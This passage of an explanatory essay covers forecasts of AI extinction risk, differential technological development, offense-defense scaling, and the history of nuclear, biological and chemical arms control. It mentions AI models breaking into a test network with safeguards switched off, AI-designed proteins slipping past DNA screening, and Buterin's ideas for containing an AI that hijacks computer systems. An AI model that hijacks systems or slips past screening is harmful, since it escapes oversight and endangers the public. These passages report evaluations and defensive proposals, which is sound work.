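Clancy gives three reasons for trusting the superforecasters. First, the people who best predicted others' forecasts tended to see less danger. Among experts, the fifth who did this best put the risk of extinction at 1.1%, and the fifth who did it worst put it at 32%. Second, some participants seemed pessimistic about everything, including risks unrelated to AI. The third of participants most worried about AI put the chance of a natural disaster, such as an asteroid impact, killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 0.14%, while the least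 worried third put it at 0.01%. Finally, he cites some slight evidence that experts do worse at this kind of forecasting.

The second reason is the best of the three. Understanding other people's opinions is a useful skill, but the majority can still be wrong. The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risk very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Another difference is that 51% of the experts dropped out, but only 19% of the superforecasters did.

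The wording of a question can affect estimates even more than who answers it. Members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. The wording probably affects practised forecasters less, but nobody had tested this when the results came out.

### How the forecasts have held up

By September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and that accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. These results weaken Clancy's third reason, which he gave before the scores were available.

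Superforecasters and experts both badly underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. On four tests of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had considered 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%. The experts did worse on climate technology, expecting far more carbon capture than companies achieved.

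Clancy notes that making a biological weapon has traditionally required rare laboratory skills, and that AI could lower this barrier. People who underestimated how fast AI would progress may therefore also have placed the danger of an engineered pandemic too far in the future.

People still disagree widely about the risk from AI. In another study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. In Jones's main example, a risk that low would justify no spending on safety.

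The institute surveyed a larger panel in May and June 2026 for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Assuming slow AI progress up to 2030, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. The median estimate was 10% if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. Many panelists thought faster progress would leave less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a catastrophe.

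These forecasts cover catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity, while Jones's limits are for extinction, so the two are not directly comparable. But one can be converted to the other, because Jones's method counts only each person's chance of dying. If such a catastrophe killed half of humanity on average, a 10% chance of one would give each person a 5% chance of death. That is almost exactly the limit Jones calculates for 10% growth without longer lives when γ is 2.

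### Who takes the risk and who gains

The models judge extinction risk using the extra pay that workers accept for dangerous jobs, with one imaginary planner deciding for everyone. Those workers have agreed to the risk and can usually leave, but nobody can opt out of a risk of extinction.

Hans Jonas drew the strictest conclusion, that nobody may gamble with humanity's existence. Taken literally, this would rule out any technology with even a tiny chance of ending the world. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson offers a more workable rule, that people may expose someone else to a risk only as part of a fair arrangement that also benefits that person. By this standard, drivers may put pedestrians at slight risk because nearly everyone benefits from roads. AI companies could meet the standard only if the people they endanger get a real share of the gains.

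In Jones's formula, the risk a person should accept depends on how much they consume now and how much they stand to gain. With γ at 2 and growth of 10% for everyone, the average American should accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 1.7%. Someone who consumes half as much should accept up to 4%, and someone who consumes twice as much only 0.8%. Poorer people therefore have more reason to accept the risk, but only if their own incomes rise. A person whose income and life expectancy stayed the same should accept none.

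The people who make the decision may also tolerate more risk than the public. Jones suggests that entrepreneurs may not be very risk-averse. If a company's founders have log utility and the public has a γ of 2, then at a 1% yearly risk the founders would want to continue for 40 years and the public for 4.5 years. Rivalry could push the founders to continue even longer.

### People not yet born

Future people cannot consent either, and Jones's models differ greatly on how much they affect the acceptable risk. In the first model, population size and the weight given to the future both cancel out, because a larger future increases the gains and losses in the same proportion. In the second model, both matter a great deal. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, giving the future more weight cuts the largest acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if lives stay the same length, but raises it from 30%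 to 91% if lives become longer.

The 91% comes from an assumption about population. Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever, and every additional person counts as a gain. When he instead keeps the number of births each year constant, the limit falls to 50%. Few people would accept even that risk of extinction for a chance to live to 200, so the result is a better reason to doubt the model's assumptions than to take the gamble.

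Jones also points out that his models treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that extinction is far worse than even a war that kills 99% of humanity, because the survivors could rebuild and have descendants for millions of years. Anyone who agrees with Parfit should set a much lower limit on acceptable risk than Jones does, unless they think refusing the technology would also put the distant future at risk.

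### Deciding without reliable odds

These calculations depend on the extra annual risk of extinction, and the available estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred. The higher estimate mostly determines the average. Someone who thinks Clancy's two groups are equally likely to be right should put the extra risk at about 0.0115% a year, which is half the experts' figure but 72 times the superforecasters'. At that level of risk, a pause would be better if the future is worth more than about 200 years of present wellbeing.

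Under the same arithmetic, any sufficiently alarming guess can dominate the decision, which is one reason Clancy does not extend his model that far. But ignoring the higher estimate would mean assuming that the experts are certainly wrong, and the scores so far don't justify that.

Uncertainty is a reason to wait only if waiting teaches people something. If they learn that the danger is small, they can end the pause, whereas extinction would be permanent. Jones cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that when a powerful technology's harms are partly irreversible, it can be best to delay adopting it. If a few more years of testing could show whether the yearly risk is nearer 1% or 2%, that knowledge would be very valuable under Jones's rule, because a 1% risk can justify decades of use but a 2% risk cannot justify any.

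## Whether protective technologies can stay ahead of dangerous ones

Delaying a dangerous technology is most useful if somebody spends the time building protection against it. Some people who reject both Andreessen's acceleration and a general halt care less about the speed of progress than about its order. They want vaccines to arrive before engineered germs, and secure software before automated hacking. Their plan works only if people can tell protective technologies from dangerous ones in advance and protection can keep up once both exist.

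### Changing the order of inventions

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, called this strategy differential technological development, and began by arguing that bans are weak. If a technology promises large profits and needs no rare materials or big factories, somebody will probably develop it even if everyone else agrees not to. A leaky ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, since a little smuggling does little harm, but not for a tiny machine that copies itself in the wild, where a single breach could be fatal. But governments and funders can often affect when an invention arrives, even if they can't stop it. In biology, Bostrom wanted to speed up work on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons as long as possible.

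The order of past inventions was partly an accident. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg sees no strong reason why long sea voyages had to come before vaccines. If vaccines had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that European ships brought to the Americas.

Sandberg's chapter builds on work by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, who divide protective technologies into three groups:

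- Safety technologies change the dangerous technology itself. From the 1960s, for example, American nuclear weapons had locks that opened only with a code.
- Defensive technologies leave the dangerous technology as it is and limit the harm, as vaccines do.
- Substitute technologies provide the same benefit with less danger. Solar power can replace coal, and newer refrigerants replaced the ones that damaged the ozone layer.

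People don't always use a protection once it has been invented. Sandberg notes that the American military resented the coded locks, was slow to adopt them, and may have deliberately set some of the codes to all zeros.

Solar power is the best evidence that people can deliberately change the timing of a technology. The price of a solar panel has fallen by about 20% each time cumulative shipments have doubled, so ten doublings cut the price by almost 90%. Government subsidies for early panels made those doublings happen sooner. Solar was an easy case, though, because it was clearly cleaner than coal and its customers wanted electricity anyway.

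Speeding up protection also requires less agreement than slowing down danger. If 30 laboratories each have a 10% chance of wrongly going ahead with a dangerous project, there is about a 96% chance that at least one of them will. The chance is the same that at least one of 30 funders will back a good protective project if each has a 10% chance of doing so. This is a good reason to put most of the effort into speeding up protection, although one funder may not be able to pay for a whole vaccine program.

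Sandbrink and his co-authors later renamed the approach. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), the peer-reviewed version of their paper, concludes that people can "sometimes" foresee a technology's effects and change its timing. The record of solar power supports this modest claim.

### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gave the idea a more political form in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, which Fortune (2023) describes as a response to Andreessen's manifesto. Buterin shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm, but he thinks the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that profit alone will not lead companies in the right direction. He calls his position "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential.

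Buterin worries more than Bostrom about who controls the defenses. Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies that reduce risk included surveillance, but Buterin prefers protections that work without a central authority deciding who the attacker is. An air filter, for instance, removes both flu viruses and engineered germs, and a government can't use it to find dissidents. He also thinks places that are easy to defend tend to be freer, and gives mountainous Switzerland as an example.

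Buterin's suggestions for stopping an AI that tried to hijack other computer systems, quoted by Bitcoinist, include secure hardware, sandboxing (confining a program so that it cannot affect the rest of the machine) and formal verification (proving mathematically that a program behaves as intended). His ideas have had some practical influence. According to the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him, the startup investor Entrepreneur First set up a "def/acc" program for founders of defensive companies.

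By January 2025, Buterin thought defensive technology might not be ready in time for very powerful AI. ChainCatcher (2025) reports that his follow-up essay, *d/acc: one year later*, proposed legal liability for those who build, deploy or use AI, and a "soft pause" that could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99%. He intended the pause for an emergency and expected it to last a year or two. Advanced chips would stop working unless several international bodies regularly approved their use.

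This proposal is in tension with Buterin's dislike of central control. To limit the danger, he wants each approval to cover either every chip or none, so that nobody could switch off one country's computers and leave the rest running. That would prevent favoritism, but the bodies granting approval would still have enormous power over the world economy.

### Lions and lambs

The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the first atomic bombs, rejected this kind of strategy in 1955. In *Can We Survive Technology?*, which Clancy quotes at length, he wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". He based this on military secrecy, because he thought governments' hard work to keep secret science apart from open science had succeeded for perhaps five years at a time. He expected any division between useful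 and harmful research to break down within ten years. He thought only a halt to all technological progress would work, but he could not imagine an industrial society accepting one. He advised adapting to each danger as it came.

His objection is strongest for general-purpose technologies. Haber's process made the same ammonia for farms and for shell factories, so nobody could have sped up one use without the other. Sandberg accepts that differential development works less well for these technologies, because their effects are unpredictable and often both good and bad.

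People can still choose what to build with a general-purpose technology, and the practical decision is usually which applications to fund first. Although electricity's dangers could not be separated from its benefits, people could develop fuses and insulation before wiring more homes.

Even a narrow technology can be hard to classify as protective or dangerous. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives the example of the missile shield that President Reagan proposed in the 1980s. It looks purely defensive, but a country that no longer feared retaliation might be more willing to attack first. When Nielsen discussed brain-computer interfaces with well-informed people, some were certain that the technology was protective and others that it was dangerous. Bostrom's 2002 paper recommended getting superintelligence early because it could help against other threats.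 Nielsen suspects that few people would now call that differential development, although he finds it increasingly plausible that such AI will be essential for protection.

Nielsen has no solution, but he recommends that independent people from different backgrounds regularly reassess what counts as protective. Funders can probably trust their judgement about fire-resistant building materials, but should be much less confident about an invention that is decades away.

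Clancy replies to von Neumann that a temporary separation might be enough. Von Neumann allowed that one could last several years, and Clancy thinks those years could be very valuable if AI is about to transform society. For example, a program that speeds up all of science might cause engineered viruses to arrive before the AI tools that could have protected people.

COVID-19 shows that even a short lead can save many lives. Scientists had studied related coronaviruses and messenger-RNA vaccines for years before 2020, and regulators authorized the first such vaccine within 11 months of the virus's genome being published. A 2022 study in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* estimated that COVID-19 vaccines prevented between 14 and 20 million deaths in their first year of use. If the vaccines had arrived a year later, most of those people would have died. A lead of a few years helps much less if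 the protection takes decades to develop.

### When both sides invest more

The offense-defense balance is how hard it is to attack compared with how hard it is to defend. Analysts often express it as a ratio. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defenses, the ratio is three to one.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show that describing the balance with a single ratio can mislead, because the balance may change as both sides spend more. A wall along a whole border may be very effective, but a wall along half of it is nearly useless because the attacker can go around it. In 1940 the German army avoided the strongest part of France's Maginot Line by going through Belgium. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done better if both countries had spent twice as much.

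They find the same pattern in computer security. A zero-day is a software flaw that an attacker knows about and the defenders do not. Suppose a system has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defenders find *D*. If both search at random, the expected number of zero-days is

*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

If a system has 100 flaws and an attacker and the defenders each find 10, the defenders will on average have found one of the attacker's 10. The attacker is left with nine zero-days, or flaws the defenders don't know about. If each side finds 50, the attacker has 25 zero-days, but the number falls to nine if each finds 90 and to zero if each finds all 100. More searching by both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this "offensive-then-defensive scaling", and they argue that better automated tools could have the same effect as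 more searching.

The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime, which is optimistic because programmers and AI write new code every day. It may be too pessimistic in another respect, since two sides with similar tools tend to find the same flaws, and this overlap helps the defenders.

Another simplification matters more. The formula treats every flaw the defenders find as one they have fixed, but hospitals and factories can take months to install an update. If they fix only a share *q* in time, the attacker can use *A* × (*N* − *qD*)/*N* flaws:

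| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Usable if defenders fix all they find | Usable if they fix 80% | Usable if they fix half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 30 | 38 |
| 90 | 9 | 25 | 50 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 | 50 |

If defenders find flaws but fix at most half of them in time, more searching by both sides never helps the defenders. Faster repairs may therefore do more for security than better search tools. Even if every flaw the defenders find is fixed in time, an attacker may need only one that they missed. In this example, each side would have to find 99 of the 100 flaws before the expected number left for the attacker fell below one.

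### Has the balance ever shifted much?

Maxwell Tabarrok doubts that new technology changes the balance between attack and defense much. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-millionfold since the 1970s, but hackers have not taken over the internet. Sequencing a human genome costs roughly a millionth of what it once did, and biological attacks have not noticeably increased. He also points out that the share of people who die in wars shows almost no long-term trend from 1400 to 2013, although armies went from swords to missiles.

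He offers two explanations. First, most attackers also have something to defend, so a technology that favors attack both helps and threatens them. Second, defenders respond to prices, and more defenses become worth buying as a new weapon threatens more. If $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, for example, the navy would pay for any countermeasure that cost less than the ships it saved.

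Deaths in war are a poor measure of the balance, however, since governments may start fewer wars when weapons become deadlier. The balance has also clearly shifted at times. Cannons made many castle walls useless, and in the First World War machine guns and barbed wire gave defenders such an advantage that the front in France barely moved for years. Tanks later helped attackers break through. This history supports a weaker version of Tabarrok's claim, that big shifts have usually been temporary, but the armies that adapted had survived long enough to do so.

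His explanations also fail in the cases that worry Bostrom most, because people who want to destroy civilization have nothing to defend. Nothing guarantees that a countermeasure exists at a price anyone can afford. No country has a reliable defense against a large attack with nuclear missiles, even though governments have worked on one for decades and their countries' survival is at stake. Governments rely instead on the threat of retaliation, which would not deter someone who did not mind dying.

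### Computer security

AI can now attack and protect computer systems far more cheaply than before. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, which reported that the two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's most difficult simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never done so. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

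The conditions favored the attackers because the institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But the network was hardened and its designers had not planted a way in, so the models had to do original security research. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168, far less than a company would pay human specialists to attempt such a break-in. The test doesn't show that the models could break into a company's network while security staff were watching, but many small organizations have no such staff.

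Anthropic reported progress on defense in October 2026, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. Working with a partner, Theorem, it had Claude write machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, collections of code that other programs use. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. People had rarely attempted such proofs because they took so long. Verifying seL4, a small operating system core, took 20 person-years.

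A proof rules out every flaw of a certain kind, including those that searches have missed, so defenders no longer need to find nearly all of them one by one. If proofs became easy to produce, they could therefore bring about the later stage of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which more effort favors defense.

Each proof covers only the claim it proves. One of Anthropic's examples shows that certain test programs, built from a library for a type of computer chip, cannot crash with a memory error. The proof applies only to programs that do one thing at a time and to inputs up to a set size. It does not protect against a stolen password or an employee who clicks on the wrong link. There are also millions of open-source packages, and a company network depends on how hundreds of programs fit together.

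The two results can't be compared directly, because the institute tested attacks on a whole undefended network, while Anthropic proved properties of separate components that were not under attack. Attackers can probably benefit sooner, because they can use a new model as soon as they get access, while defenders must also persuade thousands of organizations to install the safer software. In the long run, defenders may do better with software that somebody can afford to verify and keep up to date, but old equipment that nobody updates will remain easy to attack.

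Von Neumann's objection applies here almost exactly, since the same model can find software flaws to fix or to exploit. A developer could still give defenders a short lead by sharing a new model with the people who maintain important software before releasing it more widely. That lead would last until somebody released a comparable model without safeguards, which might be only a few months.

Encryption is a better example of a protection developed before the threat. Large quantum computers could break most of the encryption in common use, so mathematicians designed methods meant to resist them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its first three standards for such methods in 2024, when no quantum computer was powerful enough to be a threat. Organizations still have to adopt the standards, and the new methods cannot protect messages that spies have already recorded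 under the old encryption.

### Biology

Defenders have a harder task in biology than in software. A software company can update millions of machines in a day, but a vaccine has to go through trials and manufacturing before billions of people can get it. Attackers face obstacles too, especially the need for skilled laboratory work.

Recent evaluations have tried to measure whether AI lowers that barrier. Clancy describes a 2023 paper that showed how chatbots could act as tutors on dangerous topics, but critics objected that the researchers had not compared them with an ordinary internet search. Later studies included a comparison, with mixed results:

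- In 2024 the research organization RAND found no significant difference between the attack plans of teams that used the chatbots of the time and teams that used only the internet.
- In 2025 Anthropic found that people using Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high on written plans as people with only the internet.
- On a 2025 test of practical virology questions, OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own fields.

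Written tests may overstate how much AI helps in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the research organization Active Site gave 153 novices a series of virology-related laboratory tasks. About 5% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 7% of those with only the internet, which was not a significant difference. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but that could have been chance.

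This trial is the most realistic evidence, and it is fairly reassuring about the AI models of mid-2025, but it is a weak guide to the much more capable models of late 2026. All these studies are more recent than the 2022 forecasts that Clancy's estimates are based on.

Companies that make DNA to order can try to stop an attack before it starts by checking each request against lists of dangerous sequences and asking who the customer is. Sandberg argues that this screening must go beyond such lists, and in 2025 Microsoft researchers confirmed the problem by showing that some AI-designed proteins could get past the software then in use. Before publishing, they privately warned the companies and helped improve the software, which then caught about 97% of the designs judged most likely to work. This gave defenders a short lead, much like early access to an AI model. But not every supplier screens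 its orders, and machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory create another gap.

Detection can limit an attack that screening misses. Laboratories can look for new germs in sewage or patient samples. If infections double every three days, noticing an outbreak 15 days sooner means catching it at one thirty-second as many cases.

Vaccines are slower. Several governments and health organizations aim to have one ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat, less than a third of the time it took for COVID-19. At the same doubling rate, one case could in theory become more than eight billion in those 100 days. Real outbreaks slow down as people avoid each other and become immune, but even a very fast vaccine would need to be combined with measures that slow the spread.

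Masks and clean indoor air are promising because a good filter works against almost anything that spreads through the air, including germs no one has seen before. There are far too many possible germs for defenders to prepare a vaccine against each one, so vaccines cannot cover every gap in the way Garfinkel and Dafoe's model requires. Filters could protect people even if screening and the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, failed to stop an attacker.

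The main obstacle is probably money, since few building owners will pay much for air filters to prevent a pandemic that may never happen. But filters also reduce ordinary infections, and better vaccine factories help against natural outbreaks. Governments therefore have good reason to fund both, even if they accept the lowest estimates of the danger from engineered germs.

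## How past institutions governed dual-use technologies

Air filters work without any agreement between governments, but most dangerous technologies have no such simple protection. Governments have therefore tried to ban the harmful uses and keep the good ones for nuclear reactors, germs, poisons, refrigerants and gene splicing. The results range from near-complete success to a treaty that one of its sponsors secretly violated from the start.

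### Too early to know, too late to change

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma about timing. While a technology is new, governments could change it easily, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, firms, workers and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

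Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) fit this description well. Banning them around 1930 would have cost little, but they seemed unusually safe because they don't burn and are barely toxic. By 1974, when chemists discovered that CFCs endangered the ozone layer, industries worldwide depended on them.

Genus and Stirling note in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that people who cite the dilemma often neglect Collingridge's remedies. He wanted societies to keep several options open and to prefer technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct. For instance, a country with many small power stations of different kinds can give up one kind more easily than a country that relies on a few huge plants. His approach resembles Wildavsky's trial and error, but Collingridge also wanted people to choose technologies partly by how easy they would be to abandon.

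*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, compares the dilemma with about forty years of experience and finds it real but often manageable. A new technology may do harm in a familiar way. A new engine still burns fuel, for example, and chemists already know what its exhaust does. Regulators have struggled more when a technology did harm in a way no one had known about, as with ozone.

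Past institutions have also struggled when the harm depends on how people use a versatile product. Restricting the product hinders its good uses, while policing its users is difficult and limits their freedom. General-purpose technologies often pose this problem.

### Telling weapons from tools

Nearly every weapon uses technology that also has civilian uses, but states have agreed to limit only some of them. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) attribute this difference to two properties of the technology.

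The first factor is distinguishability, or how easily states can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Warships are easy to tell from cargo ships because they have large guns and heavy armor, and shipyards build them differently. It is much harder to tell a laboratory that grows germs for vaccines from one that grows them for weapons. The harder the uses are to tell apart, the more closely states need to inspect each other.

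The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Vaynman and Volpe adapted this measure from economists' work on general-purpose technologies. Integration makes inspections riskier for the inspected country. An inspector who visits a drone factory to look for banned models also learns about the permitted ones and perhaps the company's trade secrets.

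Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 military technologies. Some changed category over time, so there are 29 cases:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles to agreement (2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970) | Inspections are risky but less necessary (16 cases, including warships) |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Inspections are necessary but tolerable (6 cases, including nuclear technology) | A "dead zone" where agreements fail (5 cases, including drones and cyber weapons) |

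In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch pads. American intelligence could by then tell them apart from a distance. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed to limit their missiles.

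Peaceful spacecraft became harder to distinguish from weapons over time. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit but did not provide for inspections there, because American officials were confident that they could recognize an armed satellite. In the 1970s, however, engineers developed spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it, and these could also wreck one. The Soviets wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

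In June 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a missile agreement while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were making no progress. General hostility between them cannot explain why one negotiation succeeded and the other failed, so the technology probably made a difference.

The rest of the study is less conclusive. Vaynman and Volpe used their own judgment to categorize each technology. They count the one treaty in the dead zone, on biological weapons, as support for their theory because nobody could verify compliance with it. They left out technologies that only support weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors, partly because states have had little reason to limit them. The study therefore covers few of the broadest general-purpose technologies, although its theory implies that these would be among the hardest to control. They expect AI to fall into the dead zone,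 and suggest regulating what states do with such technologies rather than what they possess.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Two rivals could both save money by agreeing not to arm, but they seldom do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is because inspections that prove a state's compliance would also reveal other things it wants to hide from its rival. In Coe and Vaynman's view, the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, is not sufficient, because a state could allow inspections to show that it isn't cheating.

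In their model, one state might arm in secret and the other watches it. Leaving out the discount for future payoffs, the first state has no reason to cheat if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that a secret program succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects a program that has not yet succeeded. *G* is the gain from the new weapon, and *k* is the cost of the program. *S* is the reward for compliance, which a cheating state loses when the other state detects the program or sees the finished weapon.

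Suppose λ is 10%, *G* is 60, *k* is 1 and *S* is 10. Cheating is then worth 5, and the state will comply only if τ is at least 44%. But inspections also help the other state plan an attack. If a τ above 30% would make attacking more attractive than keeping the agreement, no level of inspection would satisfy both states. Dual-use technologies make this worse because inspectors must look more closely to reach the same τ when a weapons plant resembles a civilian one.

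Coe and Vaynman's main modern example is Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections. They argue that Saddam Hussein expected the United States to use what inspectors learned to help overthrow him. The obstruction convinced American officials that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Saddam later told an American interrogator that he had also feared inspections would reveal Iraq's weakness to Iran. Both motives involve inspections revealing more than compliance.

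The model's weakness is that outsiders can rarely measure how much an inspection would reveal. A government that wants to keep its weapons can cite espionage as an excuse, and its public statements would sound the same as those of a government that really fears spying.

### Five regimes

Five attempts at control differ greatly in what they restrict and who can check:

| Regime | What it restricts | Who checks | Civilian benefit kept | Main failure | Status in late 2026 |
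|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Nuclear weapons, except in five states | International inspectors | Nuclear power and medicine | Four more states have the bomb | In force, but inspectors cannot reach Iran's bombed sites |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Developing, making or keeping biological weapons | No inspectors | Almost all of biology | Large secret Soviet program | In force, still without inspectors |
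| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Making, keeping or using chemical weapons | International inspectors | The chemical industry | Syria used chemical weapons as a member | In force, with all declared stockpiles destroyed |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Making and trading chemicals that destroy ozone | Governments report, and scientists measure the air | Refrigeration and air conditioning | Illegal production of one CFC | In force, with the ozone layer recovering |
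| Recombinant DNA guidelines (1976) | Risky gene-splicing experiments | Funders and local committees | Genetic engineering, including insulin | No control over secret military work | Still a condition of American research funding |

### Nuclear energy

The Acheson-Lilienthal report, published in March 1946 by an American committee that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, was the first and most ambitious plan for controlling nuclear technology. The same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb, so the committee doubted that inspectors could ever be sure what a national plant was for. It proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run all the dangerous plants. Any such plant in national hands would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. This would have made the technology easy to police even though its civilian and military uses are hard to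 tell apart.

In June 1946, Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for international control of atomic energy to the United Nations. He had added punishments that no country could veto. Under the plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto. The talks soon stalled, and the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 ended any realistic hope for the plan.

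Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, but they could still enrich uranium if they accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons kept them and promised to negotiate disarmament.

Vaynman and Volpe think states accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because nuclear technology has few uses. A visitor to a nuclear power station learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviets would use inspectors to steal industrial secrets, but this worry was limited to nuclear technology. They also thought inspections could help by reassuring Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

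It also helped that inspectors could concentrate on the fuel. Coe and Vaynman point out that enrichment plants and reactors are large and few, while a small team could assemble a bomb at almost any military base and pass the work off as tests of ordinary explosives.

The International Atomic Energy Agency reports that it carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities in 2024. Nuclear power supplies about 9% of the world's electricity. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but nine have them now. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first nuclear test.

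IAEA inspectors originally checked mainly what governments declared, and Iraq exploited this by running a secret nuclear program alongside its declared one until the 1991 Gulf War. An additional protocol has since given inspectors more information and access. In 2024, 137 states had both this protocol and a full inspection agreement, but the IAEA could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of them.

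The most serious gap is now in Iran. Before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. A bomb typically needs about 90%, and most of the enrichment work is done by 60%. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that inspectors have not returned to those sites since the attack and that nobody outside Iran can account for the stockpile. The only plant they visited in the last quarter was the undamaged power station at Bushehr. In September 2026, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

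Coe and Vaynman's model suggests why inspectors' access may be hard to restore. Iran's enrichment plants were under inspection when they were bombed, so its leaders have reason to fear that new inspections would help with the next attack. They would have the same reason to refuse inspections if they were hiding the uranium for a weapon.

The dispute has also damaged diplomacy under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members failed in May 2026 to agree on a closing document for the third review conference in a row. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran must never seek nuclear weapons, while Iran wanted the text to condemn the attacks on its facilities. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) notes that the last treaty limiting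 American and Russian arsenals had expired that February. The Non-Proliferation Treaty remains in force, but no agreement now limits the arsenals of the countries that promised to negotiate disarmament.

### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and possession of germs and toxins in types or amounts that have no peaceful justification. It allows vaccine research and many of the steps towards making a weapon. A government that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union, as a permanent member, could veto any action against itself.

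The Soviet Union was one of the Biological Weapons Convention's three sponsors. Soon after signing, it greatly expanded its weapons program behind a civilian organization called Biopreparat, and the program eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and outsiders could not prove otherwise for more than a decade. A senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted the program in 1992. Some Soviet officials apparently believed that the Americans were cheating too, a suspicion that inspections might have reduced.

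Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001. American officials said it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefense laboratories. Vaynman and Volpe expect both problems when a technology is widely used and its military uses are hard to distinguish from its civilian ones. In 2022 members set up a working group that has discussed verification again.

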